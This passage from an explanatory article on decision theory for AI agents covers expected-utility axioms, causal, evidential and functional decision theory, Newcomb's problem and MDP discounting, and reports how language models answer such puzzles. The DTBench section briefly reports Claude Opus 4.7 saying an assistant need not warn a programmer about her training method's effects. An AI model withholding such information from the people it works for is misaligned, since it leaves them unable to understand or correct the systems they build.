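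Other axioms require that preferences be complete and transitive, that the agent be able to divide the states as finely as it needs, and that the size of a prize not change which event the agent would rather bet on. If all the axioms hold, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to rescaling, for which the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility.

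Savage's axioms require the agent to have a very large set of preferences. There must be infinitely many states, and the agent must rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including an "action" that leaves the new version working perfectly in exactly the states where it is faulty.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the construction in 1963 by allowing prizes to be lotteries with known odds, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. A finite list of states is then enough. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms supply the utilities, and the probabilities can be measured directly by having the agent choose between two gambles. The first gives the agent its best outcome if the update is faulty and its worst if the update is sound. The second gives it the best outcome with a known chance, set by the wheel, and the worst otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when that chance is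 20%, its probability of a fault is 20%. This method is much easier to use than Savage's, but it assumes known odds, which Savage had avoided.

### When choices cannot separate belief from value

Both constructions assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. Without that assumption, two agents with different beliefs can make all the same choices.

| | Sound | Faulty | Expected utility |
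|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of installing | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Utility of postponing | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Second agent's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of installing | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Utility of postponing | 112 | 28 | 70 |

The second agent thinks a fault is far more likely, but it cares less about what happens if one occurs. Its utilities are 1.6 times the first agent's if the update is sound and 0.4 times if it is faulty, which exactly offsets the difference in probability. The two agents therefore rank all possible actions the same way, and an observer could not tell them apart by their choices. Savage's theorem still yields a single probability function, but only because it assumes that utility does not depend on the state.

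This is the problem of *state-dependent utility*, and it comes up in ordinary cases. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert who is sure a candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she won't care about money if it happens. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong.

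Another of his cases, first sketched by Aumann in a letter to Savage, concerns a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks it has a 50% chance of success. In one version, money would be worth its face value to him if she lived but only its square root if she died. He can bet either on her death or on an event that he considers 10% likely and that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 he chooses the second bet, which has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × √100 = 5 for the first. For a prize of 9 he chooses the first, which has an expected utility of 1.5 against 0.9. These choices suggest opposite views about which event is likelier, although his beliefs haven't changed. They violate Savage's axiom about the size of prizes, but it isn't irrational to become more cautious after a bereavement. As Baccelli argues, the axiom is a condition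 for the measurement to work rather than a requirement of rationality.

One remedy is to ask the agent about hypothetical choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which builds on work by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome. The server's agent might have to compare "the update is faulty and the old version is running" with "the update is sound and the old version is running", at stated odds. Because the question supplies the odds, the answers reveal only the agent's values, and its ordinary choices then reveal its beliefs. Nobody can offer this choice in practice, since the update is already either faulty or sound. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that choices alone don't reveal. An AI system's behaviour may therefore not show whether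 it takes a risk because it underestimates the danger or because it gives the harm little weight. Engineers can distinguish the two more easily if they can inspect the program's stored probabilities.

### Policies that nothing beats in every state

Savage started from preferences among actions, whereas Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, started from how well each policy does in each state and asked which policies are worth considering.

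The test gives the server's agent four policies that don't involve chance. One is to follow the alarm, postponing when it sounds and installing otherwise. When the update is sound, the agent then installs 90% of the time, for an average utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97. When the update is faulty, it installs 10% of the time, for an average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 70 = 63.

| Policy | Average if sound | Average if faulty | Best when the prior chance of a fault is |
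|---|---|---|---|
| Always install | 100 | 0 | below 4.5% |
| Follow the alarm | 97 | 63 | from 4.5% to 79% |
| Always postpone | 70 | 70 | above 79% |
| Do the opposite of the alarm | 73 | 7 | never |

Doing the opposite of the alarm is dominated, since following the alarm is better in both states. None of the other three is dominated, and each maximises expected utility for some prior.

Wald's complete class theorem generalises this pattern. Under conditions Wald called weak, for any policy that doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior, there is a policy that does so under some prior and performs at least as well in every state. In the simplest version, the number of states is finite, the agent may choose between policies at random, and the set of achievable average utilities is bounded and includes its limits.

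The proof can be shown on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with its average if the update is sound on one axis and its average if the update is faulty on the other. By choosing between two policies at random, the agent can reach any point on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex shape. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states, and those weights are the prior. Without random choice, the result can fail. For example, a policy that averaged 98 if the update is sound and 20 if it is faulty would not be dominated by any single policy in the table, but following the alarm two-thirds of the time and always installing otherwise would average 98 and 42.

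With infinitely many states, the class may have to include policies that are optimal only for a limit of priors, as *Bayes Class and Wald Class* discusses. More basically, Wald's theorem assumes a complete ranking of results rather than deriving one, because he began with a number for how bad each policy's results are in each state. The theorem therefore gives an agent with preferential gaps no reason to close them. It also doesn't favour any particular prior. An agent that follows the alarm might think the chance of a fault is 5% or 75%, or it might be a simple script with no beliefs about faults.

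### What the test is worth

With a 20% prior chance of a fault, the table shows that the agent should follow the alarm, but not how much it should give up to run the test. After an alarm, installing has an expected utility of only about 31, so postponing at 70 is better. With no alarm, installing scores about 97. Before the test, the agent expects an alarm with probability 0.26, so the plan is worth

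0.26 × 70 + 0.74 × 97.3 = 90.2.

Without the test, the agent's best option is to install the update, which has an expected utility of 80. The test adds 10.2 units of expected utility before counting drawbacks such as delay or computing time, so the agent should run it if those drawbacks would reduce utility by less than that. A perfect test would add 14, because the agent would then get 100 whenever the update was sound and 70 whenever it was faulty.

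A test has no value if no result would change the decision. If this test were right only 60% of the time, an alarm would raise the chance of a fault from 20% to about 27%. That is still below the 30% at which postponing becomes better, so the agent would install regardless of the result and should not pay anything for the test.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Ramsey. For actions *a*, states *s* and test results *e*, the theorem is

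Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* and *e*) × U(*a*, *s*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(*s* and *e*) × U(*a*, *s*).

On the left, the agent chooses the best action separately for each result. On the right, it chooses one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the separate choices to letting each American state have the tax system that suits it best. Total income can't be lower than under any single national system chosen from the same options. The result concerns averages, and the agent will still install the 10% of faulty updates that pass the test.

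Skyrms states the theorem's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must not change the thing it measures or the options available afterwards. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If the server's agent expects to misread the alarm, it may do better to skip the test.

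Ahmed and Salow question another assumption, that the agent can always tell exactly what it has learned. They imagine a clock with a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, where a glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, a person who looks is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is even, and she will lose. If the hand is at an even position, she will bet on odd and lose again, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on her being unable to work out the true position from the three that remain, and philosophers dispute whether evidence can be like that.

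Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to uncertain evidence of the kind that Jeffrey's rule covers. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, showed that Good's result does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for such agents. Skyrms points out that it can also fail when an agent treats its own action as evidence about the state of the world. Such an agent may turn down free evidence because of what its later choice would indicate about that state.

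## How the agent predicts the results of its own action

The expected-utility formula depends on P(*o* | *a*), the probability of an outcome given an action. Decision theorists read "given" in two main ways and have built a separate theory on each.

*Evidential decision theory*, which Richard Jeffrey developed, treats the action as news. The agent works out how likely each state would be if it learned that it had taken the action, using conditional probabilities as it does when an alarm sounds:

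EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

*Causal decision theory* counts only what the action would bring about. David Lewis's version uses hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × U(*a*, *k*), summed over all such hypotheses *k*.

In the update example, one hypothesis, with probability 0.2, is that installing would take down the server and postponing would leave the old version running. The causal formula uses that probability for both actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the approach to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to Lewis. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978, distinguishing an action's value as good news from its usefulness in reaching the agent's goals.

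The two theories agree in ordinary problems. The encyclopedia describes a student who concludes that he shouldn't study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100, studying has a utility of −10, and his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 50% if he doesn't. Both theories then give 80 for studying and 50 for not studying, because studying is evidence that he will pass only through its effect on the exam. They also agree about the update, since the agent's decision to install it is no evidence about whether the developer made a mistake. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that intuitions about familiar decisions therefore can't settle which theory is right.

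Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree when an action and an outcome share a cause. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer, smoking has a utility of 1, and cancer has a utility of −100. Conditioning on the action gives an expected utility of −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so evidential decision theory recommends abstaining, as *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) concludes. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

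Many evidential theorists dispute this conclusion about their theory. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the "tickle defence".

### Newcomb's problem

The tickle defence helps much less in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

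| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar adds the same utility, the evidential calculation is:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential score whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

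For the causal calculation, let *q* be the player's probability that the million is in the box. Her choice can't affect the contents, so *q* is the same for both actions:

EU(one box) = *q* × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *q* is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick thought both ways of reasoning seemed valid.

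The best argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. About 99 of every 100 people who take only the opaque box leave with a million dollars, compared with about one of every 100 who take both.

The best argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in the box or it isn't. A friend who could see inside would advise the player to take both boxes, whatever he saw. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers get richer but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. As the encyclopedia explains, they can also agree that cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction would be rational, while maintaining that one-boxing itself is irrational. This concession matters more for an AI system than for a person, because designers decide an AI's dispositions in advance.

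Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. The LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* cites a 2020 survey in which about 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes, and another survey in which 31% favoured both, 21% favoured one and 47% gave some other answer.

### Programs that others can copy

A deterministic program can be predicted far more reliably than a person can, because anyone with a copy can run it on the same input and see what it does. Developers also test AI agents on simulated tasks to forecast how they will behave once deployed.

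An agent may also interact with a copy of itself. Suppose two shops use copies of the same pricing agent, and each copy must either hold its shop's price or cut it. Each shop gains 1 if both hold and nothing if both cut. If only one shop cuts its price, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, which Lewis, Gibbard and Harper recognised as a form of Newcomb's problem.

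Causal decision theory recommends slashing, because it earns 1 more than holding whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends holding if the copies are similar enough. If they choose the same action with probability *r*, holding has an expected value of 2*r* − 1 and slashing has 2 − 2*r*, so holding is better when *r* is above 75%. Two evidential agents that always matched would hold and earn 1 each. Two causal agents would slash and earn nothing, though the shops' customers would prefer them because of the lower prices.

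### Choosing a policy or an output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the player's choice by working out what the player's function will output. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a version in which the agent's causal model includes this output as a logical fact that influences both the forecast and the choice, so the agent takes one box. The agent also doesn't lower its price when competing with an exact copy of itself. But it smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the function outputs.

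A closely related proposal, *updateless decision theory*, has the agent choose the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follow that policy whatever it sees. This makes a difference if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the player, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is still right 99% of the time, a policy of taking only the million when it is there, and both boxes otherwise, has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. Always taking both has an expected value of only 11,000.

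The main objection is that such an agent knowingly takes the worse option. It sees $1,001,000, cannot change what is in the boxes, and takes only $1,000,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to functional decision theory on similar grounds, arguing that two-boxing is rational even though those who irrationally take one box usually end up with more. Defenders can reply that agents disposed to take both boxes almost never find the million there. The two sides disagree about whether to judge an action by the agent's situation or a decision procedure by its average results.

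Functional decision theory also requires working out what would have happened if a function had given a different output for the same input. A function has only one output for a given input, so this is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. There is no generally accepted method for answering such questions. It is also unclear whether a predictor with only a rough model of the agent counts as computing the agent's function.

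### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent gets less than it might have but never loses money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, constructed a case in which it loses money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time.

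Whichever box the buyer chooses contains money only 25% of the time. He can expect to get back $0.75 for his dollar, so an evidential agent buys nothing. A causal agent reasons from its current beliefs about the contents. At most one box is empty, so the agent must assign at least one of them a probability of 50% or more of containing $3. It values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. Once it has paid, it takes its own choice as evidence, values the box at $0.75 and regrets the purchase.

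Oesterheld and Conitzer then turned the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it expects to lose $0.25 on that purchase, just as an outside observer would. So it pays the $0.20, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers. The agent's probabilities obey all the usual rules. Those rules prevent a Dutch book when the probabilities don't depend on which bets the agent accepts, but here buying a box is evidence that the box is empty.

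The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, though a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict him as well as the example assumes. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and the causal agent will still pay $1 for a box worth about $0.95 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. The buyer could avoid the problem by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But if she can see him toss it and would then empty the boxes, a causal agent won't toss it, and she can exploit him as before.

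Another reply is that losses from decisions at different times are not a fair test, since evidential agents also change their minds. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, an evidential agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before seeing inside two transparent boxes, but takes both once it has seen the contents. (*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* models the problem differently and concludes that the agent one-boxes.) Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that seeing the contents explains this change of mind, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. In any case, the original offer involves only one decision.

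Causal theorists could instead modify their theory. An agent that followed on Tuesday the plan it would have committed to on Monday would refuse to pay the $0.20, but it would still buy a box when the offer involved only one decision. A more successful change lets the agent consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. The agent would then refuse to buy either box but still take both in Newcomb's problem. However, this change gives up the single set of probabilities that Savage's theory provides.

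Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their example as devastating for orthodox causal decision theory. The example is a serious problem for a program whose code a seller can read, but less urgent for an agent that nobody can predict. It doesn't show that evidential decision theory is right. Conitzer published a Dutch book against some evidential agents in 2015, and the encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

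### How language models answer

Language models have become good at working out what these theories recommend. DTBench, a test built at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes 407 multiple-choice questions about agents whose behaviour is predicted or who interact with near-copies of themselves. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

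Another 130 DTBench questions are about a model's own attitudes and have no correct answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, describes a near-perfect trend in which Anthropic models that understand decision theory better also give more answers that fit evidential decision theory. The test's developers note in the discussion that functional decision theory would almost always give the same answers, so the trend doesn't show which of the two theories the models favour. Some questions also measure other things, such as one about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a causal answer but may only reflect its view of an assistant's duties.

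*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. When the author reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. The author suggests that models that switch aren't reasoning from principle, but evidential decision theory recommends switching unless the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. Grok calculated about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, yet still chose one, which none of the theories would recommend on those figures. All six models that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. The author asked each model only a few times, and asking for its "personal" answer may have affected the results.

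Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the twins' dilemma, with the same payoffs as the pricing example. They sampled answers in groups of 16 and scored each by how well it did, on average, against the others in its group. If half the answers in a group choose holding and half choose slashing, holding scores −0.07 and slashing scores 1.07. Training therefore reinforces slashing, even though every answer would score 1 if the whole group chose holding.

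Across 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after training as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory they preferred. The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to detect, and they caution that the effect may be much weaker in the more varied environments that companies use. All these tests rely mostly on what models write about well-known puzzles, which may differ from what they do when they deal with a copy of themselves.

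### Why the axioms do not decide

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, but they don't determine which lottery each action amounts to. An evidential agent and a causal agent can therefore have exactly the same preferences between lotteries and still disagree about an action. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent treats taking one box as a 99% chance of a million dollars. A causal agent that believes there is only a 10% chance that the million is in the box treats the same action as a 10% chance of a million dollars.

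Under Savage's axioms, an agent compares actions state by state, using the same probabilities for every action, but the axioms don't specify which states to use. If the predictor's two possible forecasts count as states, two-boxing gives the better result in both. The student who decided not to study went wrong by treating "pass" and "fail" as states. Evidential theorists think that treating the forecasts as states is a similar mistake, and causal theorists disagree.

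Other representation theorems don't settle the choice between evidential and causal decision theory either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey proved one for evidential decision theory and Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory. James Joyce's more general 1999 theorem yields either theory, depending on how its probabilities are interpreted. An agent can therefore satisfy the utility axioms whether it takes one box or both in Newcomb's problem.

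## How the agent chooses over many steps

An agent that looks after a server for months must choose an action every day, and each action affects the options it will have later. Suppose the server is either healthy or degraded. A healthy server earns 10 a day and stays healthy. A degraded one earns 4 a day and stays degraded until the agent repairs it. A repair takes the server offline for a day, during which it earns nothing, but it is healthy from the next day on. When the server is degraded, waiting earns 4 today and repairing earns 0, so an agent that considered only today's earnings would never repair it.

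The agent therefore has to compare *policies*, rules that say what to do in every situation it may meet. Each policy leads to a lottery over whole histories of the server, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. (Evidential and causal decision theory agree about this server, as they do about the update.)

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a *reward* for each combination of state and action, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *n* days from now counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward today. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the server's earlier history.

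The utility of a history is its discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward and r₁ is tomorrow's. With γ = 0.9, a healthy server is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. A degraded server is worth 40 if the agent never repairs it and 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 if the agent repairs it today. For any γ below 1, never repairing is worth 4/(1 − γ) and repairing today is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so repairing is better exactly when γ is above 0.4. In that case the agent should repair the server at once, because waiting a day gains 4 today but loses 10 tomorrow, and that loss counts as 10γ today, which is more than 4.

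Two states and two actions leave few policies to compare, but 30 states with two actions each already allow over a billion. Richard Bellman's equation makes it unnecessary to list them:

V(*s*) = maxₐ [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)], summed over all next states *s′*.

Here V(*s*) is the highest expected total the agent can get from state *s*, and R(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward. The best plan is a best action now, followed by a best plan from whatever state that action leads to. Suppose a repair works only 80% of the time and the agent tries again whenever it fails. Then V(degraded) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × V(degraded)), so V(degraded) is about 87.8.

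The expression in square brackets, which researchers write as Q(*s*, *a*), scores a single action assuming the agent acts well afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state if the rules for transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action and do not change over time.

### Value iteration and backward induction

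Because V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, the agent can't evaluate the right-hand side without already knowing V. *Value iteration* starts from a guess, such as zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better guess, and repeats. With γ = 0.9 and repairs that always work, it gives the following results.

| Round | Healthy | Degraded: wait | Degraded: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
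| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 17.1 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 84.5 | 89.5 |
| Limit | 100 | 85 | 90 |

Each round shrinks the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size, so the values converge. The value of waiting converges to 85 instead of 40 because 85 is the value of waiting one day and then repairing.

The same table also applies if the company will retire the server on a known date. Row *n* then gives the values with *n* days left. On the last day the agent should wait, since there would be no later days to benefit from a repair. With two or more days left, it should repair. This method, called *backward induction*, starts by solving the last day, uses the answer to solve the day before, and continues back to today. The best action therefore depends on the date as well as the state. An agent with γ = 0.5 would repair only if at least three days remained.

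### Hidden states and unknown rules

Often the agent can't see which state it is in. Suppose its dashboard looks the same whether the server is healthy or degraded, and the earnings figures arrive only at the end of the year. The agent can then treat its belief about the server as the state. Let *p* be its probability that the server is degraded, and suppose that repairing a healthy server only loses a day's earnings. With γ = 0.9, never repairing is worth 100 − 60*p* and repairing is worth 90 in either case, so the agent should repair once *p* exceeds 1/6.

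The agent updates *p* by Bayes' rule after each new observation. If *p* is 10% and a diagnostic that is right 90% of the time reports a problem, *p* rises to 50% and the agent should repair. Running the diagnostic is also an action, so the Bellman equation already accounts for its value. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable* MDP. It is much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP because even two hidden states allow infinitely many values of *p*.

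Value iteration also requires the agent to know the rewards and the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning can estimate the same values from experience. In *Q-learning*, one of its basic algorithms, the agent stores an estimate of Q for each state and action. After each step it revises the estimate for the action it took:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ maxₐ′ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)],

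where *r* is the reward it received, *s′* is the state it reached, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's estimate for repairing a degraded server is 20, its best estimate for a healthy server is 60, and α is 0.5. It repairs the server, earns nothing and finds the server healthy. That experience suggests a value of 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the estimate moves halfway there, from 20 to 37.

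When the states and actions are few enough to list, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate. An agent that always waits will never learn what a repair is worth, so it must sometimes take actions that look worse.

### Discounting and changes of plan

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that it can also represent the risk that the agent won't be around to benefit. A daily discount factor of 0.9 fits an agent that has a 10% chance of being shut down each day and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

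Discounting by a constant factor per day is called *exponential* or geometric discounting. Economists often use *hyperbolic* discounting to describe people instead, in which a reward *n* days away counts, for example, 1/(1 + *n*) times as much as one today. Suppose a hyperbolic agent can have 50 on day 10 or 60 on day 11. Today the 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 60 is worth 60/12 = 5, so the agent plans to wait for the 60. On day 6 the two are worth 10 each, and after that the agent prefers the 50. By day 10 the 50 is worth 50 and the 60 only 60/2 = 30, so the agent takes the 50.

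*Why wait?* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should take a growing reward now if the reward grows more slowly than the agent discounts it. Here the reward grows by 20% between day 10 and day 11. Today, the agent needs growth of only 9% to find the extra day worthwhile, but on day 10 it needs the reward to double. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence of similar reversals in people, many of whom prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

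An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still wants to carry out its earlier plan when the time comes. An exponential agent is dynamically consistent because the passage of time multiplies the values of both options by the same number. It prefers the 60 if γ is above 5/6 and the 50 if γ is below 5/6, no matter which day it compares them.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. Let *d*(*n*) be the weight on a reward *n* days away. The agent's trade-off between rewards 10 and 11 days away depends on *d*(11)/*d*(10). Tomorrow the same two rewards will be 9 and 10 days away, so the trade-off will depend on *d*(10)/*d*(9). If the two ratios differ, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards. The ratio must therefore be the same for every delay, which makes *d*(*n*) equal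 to γⁿ, up to a constant multiple.

Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to weights that may also depend on the agent's age. They proved that such an agent is consistent if and only if its weights on future dates keep the same proportions as it gets older. An agent that counts every reward fully until a fixed retirement date, and nothing after it, is therefore consistent. So is one that weights each date by 1/(1 + days since launch), although its weights follow a hyperbolic curve. The ordinary hyperbolic agent is inconsistent because it measures delay from the current day, so the proportions between its weights change as it gets older.

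An agent that measures delay afresh from each new day can lose a lot of reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after and so on. An agent that counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards plans to collect the prize tomorrow. It makes the same plan every day, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third day. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare there because few games reward delay in this way. They also proved that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

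Violating Independence can also make an agent abandon its plans, even if it doesn't discount. A later section on risk explains this, and another section covers how language models discount.

### Ignoring, predicting or binding future choices

An agent whose preferences will change can treat its later choices in three ways. A *myopic* agent ignores the coming change. Each time it acts, it makes the plan that currently looks best and takes that plan's next step. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will actually do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. A *resolute* agent makes a plan and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else.

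Suppose an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + days) has a voucher it can cash for 30 today, 55 tomorrow or 100 the day after. Today these options are worth 30, 27.5 and 33.3, so the best plan is to wait for the 100. Tomorrow, though, the agent will value the 55 at 55 and the 100 at only 50.

| Agent | What it does | Receives | Value as seen today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Waits, then cashes the voucher tomorrow | 55 | 27.5 |
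| Sophisticated | Cashes the voucher today | 30 | 30 |
| Resolute | Waits both days | 100 | 33.3 |

The myopic agent ends up with 55 tomorrow, the option it ranks lowest today. The sophisticated agent foresees that it won't hold out for the 100, so it chooses between 30 now and 55 tomorrow, and takes the 30. Judged by today's preferences, it does better than the myopic agent, but it receives the least money of the three. If somebody offered to lock the voucher until the third day, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 3.3 today for the lock. The myopic agent would pay nothing because it expects to wait anyway, and the resolute agent doesn't need the lock.

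The standard recommendation is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts each later choice from the preferences it will have at that time. It can do this by backward induction, starting at the last step and working back to the present. An agent that will run forever has no last step to start from. For this case, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and show that a rational policy still exists for an agent that knows its preferences will change.

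The objection to resolute choice is that the agent knowingly takes the option it considers worse. Tomorrow it will turn down an option it values at 55 for one it values at 50, and it is unclear why a preference it no longer has should decide the choice. A defender can reply that the resolute agent gets the outcome it wanted at the start without paying for a lock. The dispute resembles the one about updateless decision theory, where an agent also follows a plan that looks worse when the time comes to act. If the agent comes to value keeping to its plans for its own sake, the conflict disappears, but its preferences are then no longer those in the example.

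Designers can make a program resolute by having it store the date on which it made its plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) takes a similar approach, letting the policy depend on the date and using the first day's weights throughout. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues (2019) combined hyperbolic discounting with a policy that depended only on the current state, so the policy could not reflect how much time had passed. The 2026 paper reports that its method learns faster and earns higher returns than the earlier one, including on Atari video games.

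An agent that discounts exponentially and satisfies Independence acts the same way under all three approaches, because the plan it makes today is the one it will want to follow tomorrow.

### When a goal can be written as rewards

In an MDP, the agent's utility is a sum of rewards, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only establishes that each history has some utility. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that a sum of rewards can capture any goal or purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

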